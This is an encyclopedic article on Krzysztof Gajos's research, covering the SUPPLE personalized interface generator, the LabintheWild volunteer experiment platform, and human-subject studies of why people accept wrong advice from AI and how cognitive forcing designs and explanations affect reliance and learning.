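# The career and research of Krzysztof Gajos, from adaptive interfaces to AI-assisted decisions

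## Doctoral work at Washington: the SUPPLE interface generator

Krzysztof Gajos is a computer scientist at Harvard University, where he holds an endowed chair named after Yahn W. Bernier and N. Elizabeth McCaw and leads the Intelligent Interactive Systems Group. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, mostly on software with some machine intelligence. His early research was on adaptive user interfaces, which software changes to suit a particular person, device or task. A simple example is a menu that moves someone's most frequent commands to the top. In his later work, he studies how people make decisions when an AI system advises them.

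Gajos reports earning a B.Sc. and an M.Eng. at MIT and a PhD at the University of Washington, then holding a postdoctoral position in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group at Microsoft Research before moving to Harvard. Daniel Weld, a computer science professor, supervised the six-year doctorate, and Jacob Wobbrock of the university's Information School became a second advisor for the last two years. The doctoral thesis, *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces* (Gajos, 2008), also credits two Microsoft researchers, Mary Czerwinski and Desney Tan, as mentors in HCI. According to the Benefunder profile *Using machine learning to enhance human efficiency, learning and creativity*, Gajos was visiting faculty at Ashesi University in autumn 2005, graduated in June 2008 and spent one year in the Microsoft post.

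Gajos spent most of his doctoral years on SUPPLE, a program that generates a personalized interface by searching for the layout it estimates will suit the user best. He begins his thesis by complaining that designers usually picture an able-bodied person with ordinary eyesight, sitting still in a warm room with a mouse. Someone with a hand tremor, or someone on a jolting bus, then struggles because the interface doesn't fit their abilities or situation, not because of anything inherent in using a computer. Companies cannot redesign every program by hand for every such person. Assistive devices help, but only about 60 percent of the people who need them use them, and many give them up because of cost, complexity and upkeep. Gajos proposed to let software do the redesigning. The first paper on SUPPLE dates from 2004, and in 2019 it won an award for lasting impact from the conference that had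 published it, according to Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2019).

### From a description to a layout

*Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) gives the fullest account of the system. Its running example is a controller for the lights, ventilation and projector in a classroom.

The programmer first writes an abstract description of what the interface must do. It names the pieces of information that pass between person and program and groups them in a tree. For example, a light has a power switch (on or off) and a level (a whole number from 0 to 10), and several lights form a light bank. The description contains no sliders or buttons. The programmer can add constraints, such as requiring all three lights to look alike. This took 77 lines of code for the classroom controller and 515 for an email client.

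SUPPLE also needs a model of the device, which consists of the available widgets and the device's constraints, especially its screen size. Widgets are the visible parts of an interface, both controls (sliders, checkboxes, drop-down lists) and the containers that hold them (tabs, pop-up windows).

The last input is a usage trace, which records the elements a person changed, the order of the changes, and the old and new values. Because the trace refers to elements and not to widgets, SUPPLE can use a trace from a desktop computer when it lays out the interface on a phone. For a new program, the designer can supply a typical trace.

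A cost function then gives every possible layout a number. In the 2010 paper it has this form, with the notation slightly simplified:

cost(R, T) = Σₑ Σₖ uₖ · fₖ(R(e), T)

Here R is a rendering, which assigns a widget to every element of the description, and T is the usage trace. The first sum runs over the elements e, and R(e) is the widget assigned to e. The second runs over the factors, numbered k = 1 to K. Each factor fₖ measures one property of the widget, usually scaled by how often the person uses the element, and its weight uₖ sets how much that property counts. One factor equals the number of times the element is used if the element is a number and the widget is a slider, and zero otherwise. Another counts how often the person has to switch between tabs. The desktop version of SUPPLE has nearly 50 factors.

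Because the total is a sum over elements, SUPPLE can evaluate an unfinished layout, and the search depends on this. It takes the elements one at a time and first tries the widget that adds least to the total. After each choice, it rules out every widget for the remaining elements that would no longer fit on the screen. It then calculates the lowest total the unfinished layout could still reach by adding the total so far to the smallest amount each remaining element could contribute. If the result is no better than the total for the best complete layout found so far, SUPPLE abandons that branch of the search. This method, called branch and bound, finds the exact minimum because it discards only layouts that cannot improve on the best one found.

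An example with invented figures shows the steps. A screen has 120 pixels of height for two controls, brightness and video source. Brightness can be a slider (60 pixels, 1 unit of effort per use) or a spinner with small up and down arrows (30 pixels, 3 units per use). Video source can be a set of radio buttons (90 pixels, 1 unit per use) or a drop-down list (30 pixels, 2 units per use). Anna changes the brightness ten times a day and the source twice, and Ben does the opposite.

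| Layout (invented figures) | Height | Fits in 120? | Cost for Anna | Cost for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, radio buttons | 150 | No | 12 | 12 |
| Slider, drop-down list | 90 | Yes | 14 | 22 |
| Spinner, radio buttons | 120 | Yes | 32 | 16 |
| Spinner, drop-down list | 60 | Yes | 34 | 26 |

For Anna, the search starts with the slider. That leaves 60 pixels, too few for the radio buttons, so the search adds the drop-down list, for a total score of 14. It then tries the spinner, which scores 30 for ten uses. The lowest-scoring source control would add 2. Since 32 is worse than 14, the search drops both spinner layouts without completing either. Ben has the same screen and the same scores per use, but he gets the spinner and the radio buttons because his usage trace is different.

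Real interfaces are far larger. Gajos and colleagues timed SUPPLE on eleven of them, each at 101 screen sizes. The smallest had 216 possible layouts and the largest, a stereo controller, had about 2.8 × 10¹⁷. The median search took under a second for every interface, and the slowest search took a little over a minute. The hard cases are at medium screen sizes, because the lowest-cost widgets fit on a large screen and almost nothing fits on a tiny one. The cost function also cannot efficiently handle the proportions of the whole window, so SUPPLE sometimes produced tall, thin designs on very large screens.

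### Learning the costs from a person

Fifty weights are too many to set by hand, so Gajos and Weld built ARNAULD, which infers them from a person's stated preferences. It shows two versions of the same control, such as a slider and a drop-down list for a light, and asks which the person likes better. Because choosing sliders may affect the rest of the interface, a follow-up question might compare a full interface that has sliders but needs tabs with one that has drop-down lists and fits on one page. People can also change what they dislike in a finished interface, and ARNAULD learns from the change. Each answer becomes a constraint (this layout must rank above that one), and the program looks for weights that satisfy the constraints by as wide a margin as possible. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008), a summary of the project, reports that ARNAULD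 needs 40 to 55 answers.

The team also measured people's movements with a test called the AbilityModeler, in which a person points at targets, drags objects, picks items from lists and clicks repeatedly on one spot. Fitts's law, the usual tool for predicting such movements, estimates pointing time from a target's distance and size, but it fits many people with impairments badly. One person who used an eye tracker, for instance, was sensitive to the size of targets but not to their distance. The AbilityModeler therefore selects the relevant variables for each person and fits a separate statistical model.

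With that model, SUPPLE rates each layout by the expected time to use it, which is the time to move between widgets plus the time to operate each one. This makes the search harder because SUPPLE cannot calculate how long a movement takes until it has placed both endpoints. It therefore assumes the shortest distance and the largest target still possible, which gives a lower bound on the time. For one fairly simple interface, using this bound cut the search from more than five hours to 3.6 seconds. The slowest search took 20.6 minutes, which is tolerable for a person whose abilities change little, since the program can store the result.

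Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld described an early pilot of the ability-based version in *Automatically generating user interfaces*. One user completed tasks she could not do at all with a standard interface. The others saved 20 percent of their time on average, with individual results ranging from a 3 percent slowdown to a 43 percent speedup.

### The study with motor-impaired participants

The main test involved 6 able-bodied people in their twenties and 11 people with motor impairments, aged 19 to 56. The impairments came from conditions that included spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and Parkinson's disease. One man moved a trackball with his chin. On the first day, each person answered ARNAULD's questions and took the ability test. The ability test took about 25 minutes for able-bodied participants and 30 to 90 minutes for those with motor impairments.

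On the second day, participants used three dialog boxes: font formatting and printing, both modeled on Microsoft Word 2003, and one that the researchers invented. Each had three versions: a baseline that copied the manufacturer's design (or a typical design, for the invented dialog box), one based on the participant's stated preferences, and one based on their measured abilities. A moving orange frame showed which control to set next, so the recorded times mostly reflected operating the controls and included very little searching for them.

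| Average over all 17 participants | Baseline | Preference-based | Ability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per set of tasks | 28.2 s | 26.0 s | 21.3 s |
| Time operating widgets | 8.29 s | 5.76 s | 0.84 s |
| Operations with an error | 3.96% | 2.57% | 0.93% |

In the 2010 paper, Gajos and colleagues reported that motor-impaired participants saved 28 percent of their time with the ability-based version and 10 percent with the preference-based one. Able-bodied participants saved 18 and 4 percent, respectively. The thesis reports individual gains for motor-impaired participants of 8.4 to 42.2 percent, with a mean of 26.4 percent. Gajos calculated there that SUPPLE closed 62 percent of the performance gap between the two groups. Individual figures ranged from 32 to 103 percent, so at least one person more than closed the gap.

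The generated designs differed a great deal. One participant, who was slow but precise, got small targets all on one page. The chin-trackball user, who moved fast but inaccurately, got large targets, which meant more scrolling. This participant worked as an IT consultant and could not use speech recognition or comfortably use keyboard shortcuts. The chin-trackball user had been the slowest with the standard designs, and SUPPLE nearly halved the gap with the able-bodied group.

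Motor-impaired participants also rated the ability-based version easier to use (6.00 on a seven-point scale, against 4.18 for the baseline) and much less tiring. They saw no significant difference in attractiveness. Able-bodied participants worked faster with the ability-based version but found it less attractive (3.24, against 5.14 for the baseline) and had no detectable overall preference.

The study was small, and the generated dialog boxes had more screen space than the originals, which favored SUPPLE. Space alone cannot explain the gain, since the preference-based versions had just as much and did far less well. But no participant used an interface built from another person's measurements, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from fitting the individual and how much from large, simple controls that would have helped almost anyone in the study.

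### The dispute over interfaces that change

Many HCI researchers distrusted adaptive interfaces. Ben Shneiderman, a prominent critic, argued that people need interfaces they can understand, predict and control. If software rearranges itself based on what a learning algorithm infers, people lose track of where things are. Pattie Maes and other artificial intelligence researchers replied that software can save people work by learning their habits. Experiments had not settled the debate. The slides for *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), by Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, list seven earlier studies, of which two favored adaptation, two went against it, and the others were mixed or unclear.

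The objection applies directly to software that adapts to the task of the moment, but not to an interface built from a one-time ability test, which stays the same until its user asks for a change. The team compared several designs for the first kind of adaptation. The most successful was the split interface, which copies commands that a person will probably need into a marked area and leaves everything else where it was. Anyone who ignores the marked area loses only a little screen space. The team used this design in SUPPLE.

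It was still unclear whether such an area should follow a rule people can understand or a more accurate algorithm that they can't. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested this in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008) with 23 volunteers, using a modified version of Microsoft Word. The program showed a picture of a button, and the participant had to find and click it, either in its usual menu or on an adaptive toolbar with eight buttons. In half the conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that participants worked out easily. In the other half, its contents changed at random to imitate an algorithm too complex to follow. The researchers fixed the order of the buttons so that the toolbar contained the right one either 50 or 70 percent of the time.

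Contrary to their expectations, predictability did not matter more than accuracy for satisfaction or use of the toolbar. Higher accuracy cut the average time for a set of tasks from 197 to 177 seconds and raised use of the toolbar from 71 to 86 percent of the cases where it could help. Predictability had no significant effect on either measure. Participants worked faster with a random toolbar that was 70 percent accurate than with a predictable one that was 50 percent accurate, and they found the random one more useful and less frustrating.

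The results partly supported the sceptics. With the predictable toolbar, participants felt more in control (4.73 on the seven-point scale, against 3.73) and knew better when to look at it. In a small eye-tracking sample, people looked at the toolbar in vain 34 percent of the time when it was predictable and 41 percent when it was not. Gajos and colleagues concluded that greater accuracy cannot fully make up for lower predictability, because the two affect different kinds of satisfaction. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, and the task was just clicking buttons. It is decent evidence that a hard-to-predict toolbar can be worth having when the rest of the screen stays still, but it provides little evidence about months of work in a program that moves its menus.

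### Ability-based design and generated interfaces today

Wobbrock and Gajos generalized the argument behind the motor-impairment study into an approach called ability-based design. Wobbrock, Kane, Gajos and colleagues set it out in 2011 and suggested that accessible computing had fallen short partly because it centered on disability. Ability-based design starts from what a person can do and makes the system adapt to that. Slides from a University of Washington course contrast this with universal design, in which one fixed design should suit as many people as possible, and use SUPPLE as an example. Researchers are still working on the usable definition of ability that the approach needs, and Mitchell and Wobbrock (2024) tried to define "motor ability" in measurable terms.

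One practical barrier to using SUPPLE was that somebody had to write the abstract description. Designers prefer to begin with concrete sketches, and most programs mix interface code with other code. Gajos meant the system to serve people whom designers' interfaces fail, not to replace designers. In his thesis, he expected designers' work to remain better for typical users in typical situations.

Language models have since removed much of the barrier, because they can write a working interface from an ordinary request. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) presents generated interfaces as an extension of SUPPLE and ability-based design. The older work supplies the principle of learning a user's capabilities and adapting to them, and the language model can apply it to messy material such as a third party's web page or a seller's photo. *DuetUI* (2025) counts SUPPLE among the pioneering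 systems that treated layout as optimization. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) contrasts SUPPLE, which searches a predefined space of layouts, with language models, which can create new structures as they run. The paper's method is similar in spirit to ARNAULD, in that it learns a person's taste from a few choices between complete interfaces.

The connection lies more in aims and principles than in algorithms. SUPPLE could prove that its layout scored best among those that met every constraint, but a language model offers no such proof. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026), which treats ability-based design as a foundation, cites tests in which earlier models, including ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly broke web accessibility standards. Automated checks cannot fully replace the missing guarantee. As *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* points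 out, a rebuilt shopping page could get a perfect score from an accessibility checker and still be worse than the original if it had dropped 30 percent of the product details.

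## The Harvard research group, its teaching and LabintheWild

The Intelligent Interactive Systems Group at Harvard dates from September 2009, the year after Gajos finished his doctorate. Its research now extends well beyond the layout of controls. The group still works on accessibility, developing tools that detect and measure motor impairments. Gajos co-wrote a 2026 study that remotely tracked changes in movement and speech in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He also lists contributions to creativity support, health informatics and social computing, which includes crowdsourcing (splitting a job among many people online). His current interests include design for equity and social justice.

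Katharina Reinecke, his collaborator on LabintheWild, was at Harvard when the two began measuring how people react to websites. Reinecke then moved to the University of Michigan and later to the University of Washington. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, worked with Gajos and others on a web tool that helps people with complex chronic illness set goals. The publications list of CHARM, a Harvard center for human-centered AI, includes a 2026 randomized trial of the tool. Finale Doshi-Velez, a machine learning researcher, has co-written several of his recent papers on AI-assisted decision-making. Elena Glassman, who works on tools for reading and writing, is his colleague at CHARM.

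Several doctoral students have turned the group's research toward people whom software can harm or overlook. Zana Buçinca, who defended a dissertation in April 2025, studied how AI support affects workers' decisions and skills. Zilin Ma, who defended in May 2025, examined the benefits and dangers of chatbots as support for LGBTQ+ people, showed how dating sites could reduce racial bias in how users choose partners, and built tools for humanitarian negotiators.

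Sohini Upadhyay studies people who want to challenge an automated decision. A common proposal is to tell them what would have to change to get a different decision, but in 2025 Upadhyay presented evidence that this may not be the best way to help them. Hongjin Lin studies partnerships between AI developers and community organizations. For a 2026 paper, Lin, Gajos and others analyzed 35 funding documents covering about $410 million of investment in "AI for social good".

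### How LabintheWild works

The main test of SUPPLE had 17 participants. A study of that size can detect a large effect, but it cannot show how the effect varies with age, country or temperament. Behavioral research also relies heavily on students in Western countries, whom psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). Reinecke and Gajos launched LabintheWild in July 2012 to reach more, and more varied, people than they could in a laboratory.

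A volunteer picks an experiment by its slogan, such as "Test your social intelligence!", reads a consent form and spends 5 to 15 minutes on the task. A results page then compares the volunteer with other participants. Volunteers aren't paid and don't need an account. The results page has buttons for sharing the experiment and suggests two others, so popular experiments bring traffic to less popular ones. When the researchers added a message asking participants to spread the word to people over 50, the average age of participants rose noticeably.

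The feedback does not have to match the research question. In a study of motor performance, people had to click on dots for about five minutes. Because this was dull, the researchers built a statistical model that estimated a person's age from their mouse movements, and they advertised the experiment as "Can we guess your age?" The consent form still explained the real purpose. More than 550,000 people finished the experiment.

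Because LabintheWild does not use accounts, researchers cannot follow a volunteer over time or combine one person's results from several experiments, and they have to ask people whether they have taken a test before. They also avoid experiments that depend on deceiving participants, because a volunteer might tell friends about the deception.

In *LabintheWild* (2015), Reinecke and Gajos counted 2,072,384 visits from 219 countries and regions by April 2014, and 744,739 completed sessions across eleven experiments. They do not know how many different people that represents. The age-guessing and social intelligence tests supplied about 92 percent of the sessions, while an experiment on visual complexity drew 176 people. UW CoMotion's *LabintheWild*, a University of Washington page, gives a total of 5 million completed studies for the site's first decade.

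The obvious alternative to LabintheWild was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. About 66 percent of LabintheWild participants lived outside the United States, whereas earlier surveys had found that 81 percent of Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States or India. The LabintheWild volunteers were 29 on average, against 32 on Mechanical Turk, but covered a wider range of ages because Mechanical Turk excludes minors. They were no more typical in education, as 73 percent were in college or had a degree. The site was available only in English at the time. Reinecke and Gajos accept that their sample is still more educated and richer than the world's population.

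### Whether the data are reliable

Unpaid strangers working at home may lie, lose interest or get interrupted. About 5 percent of LabintheWild participants leave comments, and some of them describe these problems. One reported a cat on the keyboard, another said they had taken a memory test while very drunk, and a third admitted to giving a false age of 99. Researchers can remove some bad data by asking participants about cheating and distraction, but they cannot tell how many people don't report these problems.

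Reinecke and Gajos therefore repeated three laboratory experiments. In the first, people saw each website for half a second, rated its appeal, and later rated the same sites again. If someone answers carelessly, their two sets of ratings will correlate poorly. In the original study of 20 people, 75 percent had correlations above 0.80. On LabintheWild, 86 percent of the 199 participants aged 18 to 24, who were probably close in age to the original students, also had correlations above 0.80. Among all 10,735 North American volunteers in the analysis, only about 51 percent did. Most of the others were still fairly consistent, since 92 percent of the whole group had correlations above 0.60.

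The second experiment tested memory. Volunteers memorized one to six symbols and then judged whether the next symbol shown was one of them. Laboratory studies since 1966 had found that response time rises linearly with the number of symbols memorized. The volunteers' response times also rose linearly, by 51.8 milliseconds per symbol, and the volunteers were at least as accurate as students in a recent laboratory version of the experiment.

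For the third, participants looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described each person's emotion. Average scores did not differ significantly between the original British participants and matching British volunteers. This is limited evidence that the groups performed alike, because the original groups had only 50 to 67 people each and two of the four differences would have been significant without a correction for multiple tests. The volunteers scored higher in both cases, so there is no sign that they tried less hard.

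Ye, Reinecke and Robert (2017) compared volunteers with paid workers in *Personalized Feedback Versus Money*, using the website-rating task. Each person's two ratings of the same site differed by an average of 0.85 points on a nine-point scale for 29,999 volunteers and 0.95 for ordinary Mechanical Turk workers. This small gap disappeared for "Master" workers with strong records, who averaged 0.86. Giving paid workers personal feedback as well as money did not make them more consistent, so the volunteers' advantage may come more from who visits LabintheWild than from the feedback.

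Huber and Gajos (2020) later extended the method to virtual environments in *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*, which repeated a laboratory study online. In it, 311 volunteers from 52 countries found their way out of virtual mazes. Men finished faster and made fewer errors, as they had in the laboratory. The original researchers had also concluded that men learned faster, but in the online version women improved more from one attempt to the next.

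Self-selection is harder to deal with than carelessness. Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017), in *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, asked 7,674 LabintheWild participants why they took part. Those who took part out of boredom paid less attention and dropped out more often than those who wanted to help science. Different experiments also attracted people with different motives, which could affect the results. Removing inattentive participants does not solve this, because it can leave too few people of one kind in the sample. The replications are good evidence that volunteers can be trusted on short, engaging tasks, but they do not establish that a country's volunteers resemble the rest of its population.

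### Website preferences in 43 countries

That limit matters for one of the site's best-known findings. In *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World* (2014), Reinecke and Gajos asked whether one website design can appeal to everyone. Between June 2012 and August 2013, 39,975 volunteers from 179 countries rated screenshots from a pool of 430. Each person saw 30 screenshots for half a second at a time, rated them from 1 to 9, and then rated them again in a new order. The researchers discarded pairs of ratings that differed by more than two points.

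Software scored every screenshot for colorfulness (1 to 9) and visual complexity (1 to 10). Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues had developed the scoring method in *Predicting Users' First Impressions of Website Aesthetics* (2013), drawing on measures such as color saturation and the number of text and image areas. Reinecke and Gajos then estimated the score that each group of people found most appealing.

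| Group | Preferred colorfulness (1–9) | Preferred complexity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Women | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Men | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Over 50 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Pre-high school education | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Doctorate | 5.0 | 4.0 |

People generally liked moderate complexity, and they disliked cluttered pages much more than very plain ones. Tastes differed more between countries than between men and women. People in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, among other countries, preferred muted sites, with appeal peaking at a colorfulness between 3.6 and 4.4. The peak was 6.1 for the United States, 6.9 for Chile and Malaysia, and 7.6 for Macedonia. Russians preferred the simplest pages, with a peak at 2.5 for complexity, while the peaks for Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Chile were between 4.6 and 4.8. Neighboring countries often had similar tastes, which Reinecke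 and Gajos attributed to cultural exchange, for example through migration.

For the comparison of countries, the researchers left out anyone who had lived abroad for six months or had a parent of another nationality. That left 18,448 people in 43 countries, 43 percent of them in the United States. A country needed 1,000 pairs of ratings to qualify, which about 40 volunteers could supply at the average number of usable pairs per person. The volunteers also had to read instructions in English, so the figures for the smaller countries may describe their English-speaking internet users better than their populations.

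The averages also predict individual taste poorly. Colorfulness, complexity and demographic background together explained 7 percent of the variation in ratings. The full model explained 47 percent, but only because it also allowed for differences between particular websites and particular raters. Designers can use the national averages as a first guess for a new audience, but they can learn one person's taste better by asking that person, as Gajos had done with SUPPLE.

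Other researchers have used LabintheWild's volunteers to examine AI. For *NLPositionality* (2023), participants relabeled examples from existing datasets, including one on social judgments. To measure whose views the datasets and AI models reflect, the researchers calculated how closely each demographic group's answers matched the original labels and the models' predictions.

### Personality and the use of adaptive interfaces

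Gajos also used LabintheWild to return to a question from his doctoral years. Split interfaces had helped people on average, but checking the marked area for a copied command takes mental effort, even when it saves clicks. With Krysta Chauncey of Draper Laboratory, he tested whether some people are less willing to make that effort.

The relevant trait is Need for Cognition, the psychological term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It reflects inclination rather than intelligence. For *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load* (2017), Gajos and Chauncey measured it with four questions and extraversion with another four.

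The researchers advertised the experiment as a multitasking test. Participants had to find items in a menu with several levels. A toolbar held copies of up to six recently used items, and it contained the right item half the time. Participants also had to remember between zero and six letters and numbers during each block of 20 selections, to test whether people would ignore the toolbar when their minds were busy. The researchers measured how often people used the toolbar when it contained the item they needed.

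| Comparison | Toolbar use at lowest level | Toolbar use at highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols to remember (0 or 6) | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| Need for Cognition | 70.6% | 81.6% |
| Extraversion | 82.9% | 76.1% |

Among 16,373 participants, the memory task made almost no difference. Personality mattered more in the analysis of the 4,866 people who answered enough of both questionnaires. Gajos and Chauncey found that the differences remained after controlling for age, gender, education and computer use, and suggested that adaptive interfaces may need to adapt to their users' traits.

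The study is correlational, and the researchers did not measure intelligence or memory span, either of which might explain part of the pattern. They analyzed how often people used the toolbar, not how much time it saved. The sample was skewed, with only 45 people in the lowest Need for Cognition group and 1,049 in the highest, perhaps because the participants had chosen to take a mental test for fun. Still, an average improvement can hide a group that benefits less from a feature, and a laboratory study with a couple of dozen people would probably have missed that group.

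### Teaching, service and honors

Gajos's graduate teaching followed his research closely. The course list in Gajos's *Teaching* starts in fall 2009 with CS 279, a class on intelligent interactive systems. Its theme was crowdsourcing in 2012 and HCI research at scale in 2013. In 2014, two years after LabintheWild launched, the class studied systems in which volunteers do useful work as a by-product of something they already want to do.

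Gajos has taught CS 179, an undergraduate course on design, since spring 2010. Its title was "Design of Usable Interactive Systems" until 2014, and the word "Useful" was added in 2015. According to Harvard's *Teaching*, the course is now CS 79 and has no prerequisites. Students complete two large team projects and learn to uncover needs that customers cannot put into words.

In fall 2015 he also taught a course on entrepreneurial solutions to social and economic problems in developing countries. His usual graduate course is now CS 276, Design, Technology and Social Impact, where students study technical, social and organizational interventions and ways to anticipate their wider effects. The change from CS 279 to CS 276 matches the group's shift from studying how a system performs for its user to studying how it affects other people.

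A Sloan Research Fellowship helped fund both the 2014 website study and the 2015 LabintheWild paper. Gajos also lists best-paper awards from CHI, COMPASS and IUI, three conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery. The first SUPPLE paper received the 2019 Most Impactful Paper Award from IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Gajos was co-editor-in-chief of the association's journal on interactive intelligent systems from 2013 to 2016, general chair of UIST, a conference on user interface technology, in 2017, and program co-chair of IUI in 2022.

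## Experiments on why people accept wrong advice from AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice or information and a person makes the final choice. For example, a doctor might see a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default. Buçinca told Harvard's engineering school that the European Union's AI Act and similar policies call for human oversight on the assumption that people will catch the system's mistakes.

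People often miss an AI system's mistakes and accept its wrong suggestions, which researchers call overreliance. By 2020, several experiments had found that people with AI help made better decisions than people alone but worse ones than the AI alone. The usual remedy was to add explanations so that people could see when the system's reasoning was faulty. Gajos's group first asked whether researchers were testing those explanations properly.

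Many studies had participants predict what an AI would decide, or say how much they trusted it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared such measures with real decisions. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time and explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

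When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, 58 percent trusted the version with pictures more. When 65 people made the decision themselves, 65 percent trusted the version with lists more. But when the AI was wrong, this group answered correctly 48 percent of the time with lists and 63 percent with pictures. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it when making a decision.

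### Making people think first

The next experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tried to get people to analyze each AI recommendation. The paper proposed that people rarely do this and instead form a general idea of how good the AI is. Psychologists distinguish quick thinking by rules of thumb from slow, deliberate analysis. Hospitals interrupt quick thinking with cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which are designed to make a person think about a case before accepting advice on it.

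Participants had to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. In an invented example, a participant sees a photograph of chicken, rice and green beans. The participant picks the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a menu of about ten, some of which are not on the plate, then chooses a replacement from a second menu of ten. The best replacement greatly reduces the carbohydrates and has a similar flavor. The researchers measured flavor similarity as the number of flavor molecules two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either.

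In this trial, the simulated AI fails to recognize the rice. It lists chicken and green beans and suggests four replacements for the beans, with figures for carbohydrates and flavor. A participant who checks the list can easily see that rice is missing.

Two "simple" designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs changed the timing:

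- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise the answer.
- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

A sixth condition had no AI. The analysis covered 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Most used two of the designs, because the researchers also tried three others that they did not report. With each design, workers answered a practice question and twelve real ones, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve.

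| Average result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing designs therefore reduced overreliance on the first choice by a quarter, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given no advice. Forcing also did not raise accuracy across all questions. It helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so it probably lowered accuracy slightly where the AI was right. Schoeffer (2025) stresses this distinction between how people rely on an AI and how good their decisions are.

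Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and liking were also slightly lower, though not significantly. People tended to handle wrong advice best with the systems they liked and trusted least, which was clearer evidence of a trade-off. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that leads users to accept the most wrong advice.

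The researchers also split participants at the median for Need for Cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, which Gajos had measured on LabintheWild. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the high group, while the rise from 3 to 6 percent in the low group was not significant. For the first choice alone, the groups gained about equally. The high group benefited more overall but disliked forcing, while the low group rated both kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggested that stricter designs might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

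### Whether the effect comes from the person or the experiment

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. They dispute the idea that overreliance is mainly a failure to think, and argue that explanations can reduce it when they make checking easy enough. The 2020 results fit this view quite well, since people caught more errors when they could compare pictures than when they had to reason from a list of ingredients. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people avoid effort in both, but if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a designer can make checking easier instead of making the person wait.

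Other researchers suspect that much of people's acceptance of wrong advice in these experiments comes from doing a long series of tasks. Someone who answers 26 questions about meals for $2.50 has good reason to rush, and many real decisions don't come in a long series. The 2021 experiment cannot rule this out. Gajos and his coauthors expected the findings to apply to serious decisions because even experts use mental shortcuts, but they tested only one low-stakes task.

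Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has questioned when forcing functions are interesting. If a design makes people reject more advice, they will also accept less bad advice. A forcing function is most useful if it makes people more selective about which advice they accept. The 2021 experiment gives little evidence of that, because overall accuracy did not change.

### Whether people learn from the advice

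Advice can help people learn as well as get the current decision right. A junior doctor who asks a colleague about a case usually comes away knowing more. This is incidental learning, which happens in the course of a task without teaching. It requires some thought about the information, so researchers can also use it to test whether people engage with an AI's explanations.

Gajos and Mamykina ran that test in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), with participants from LabintheWild and Mechanical Turk. People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it. The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement each person achieved. Someone who went from 50 to 75 percent correct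 would score 0.5, and someone who got worse would have a negative score.

Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested a different kind of AI help. For comparison, every participant also answered some questions without AI and then learned whether the answer was right, with or without an explanation.

| AI help | Gain while helped | Learning from AI help | Learning from right/wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
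|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions, but people learned only when the AI withheld its recommendation and let them work out what the explanation implied. A replication gave the same result. People high in Need for Cognition again gained more, with a learning score of 0.388 compared with 0.255.

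Answering before seeing the AI's advice (the middle row) was one of the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance in 2021, but here people learned no more from it than from being told only "correct" or "not quite." Gajos and Mamykina suggested that answering first may work by making people stick to their own judgment, rather than by making them consider the AI's reasons.

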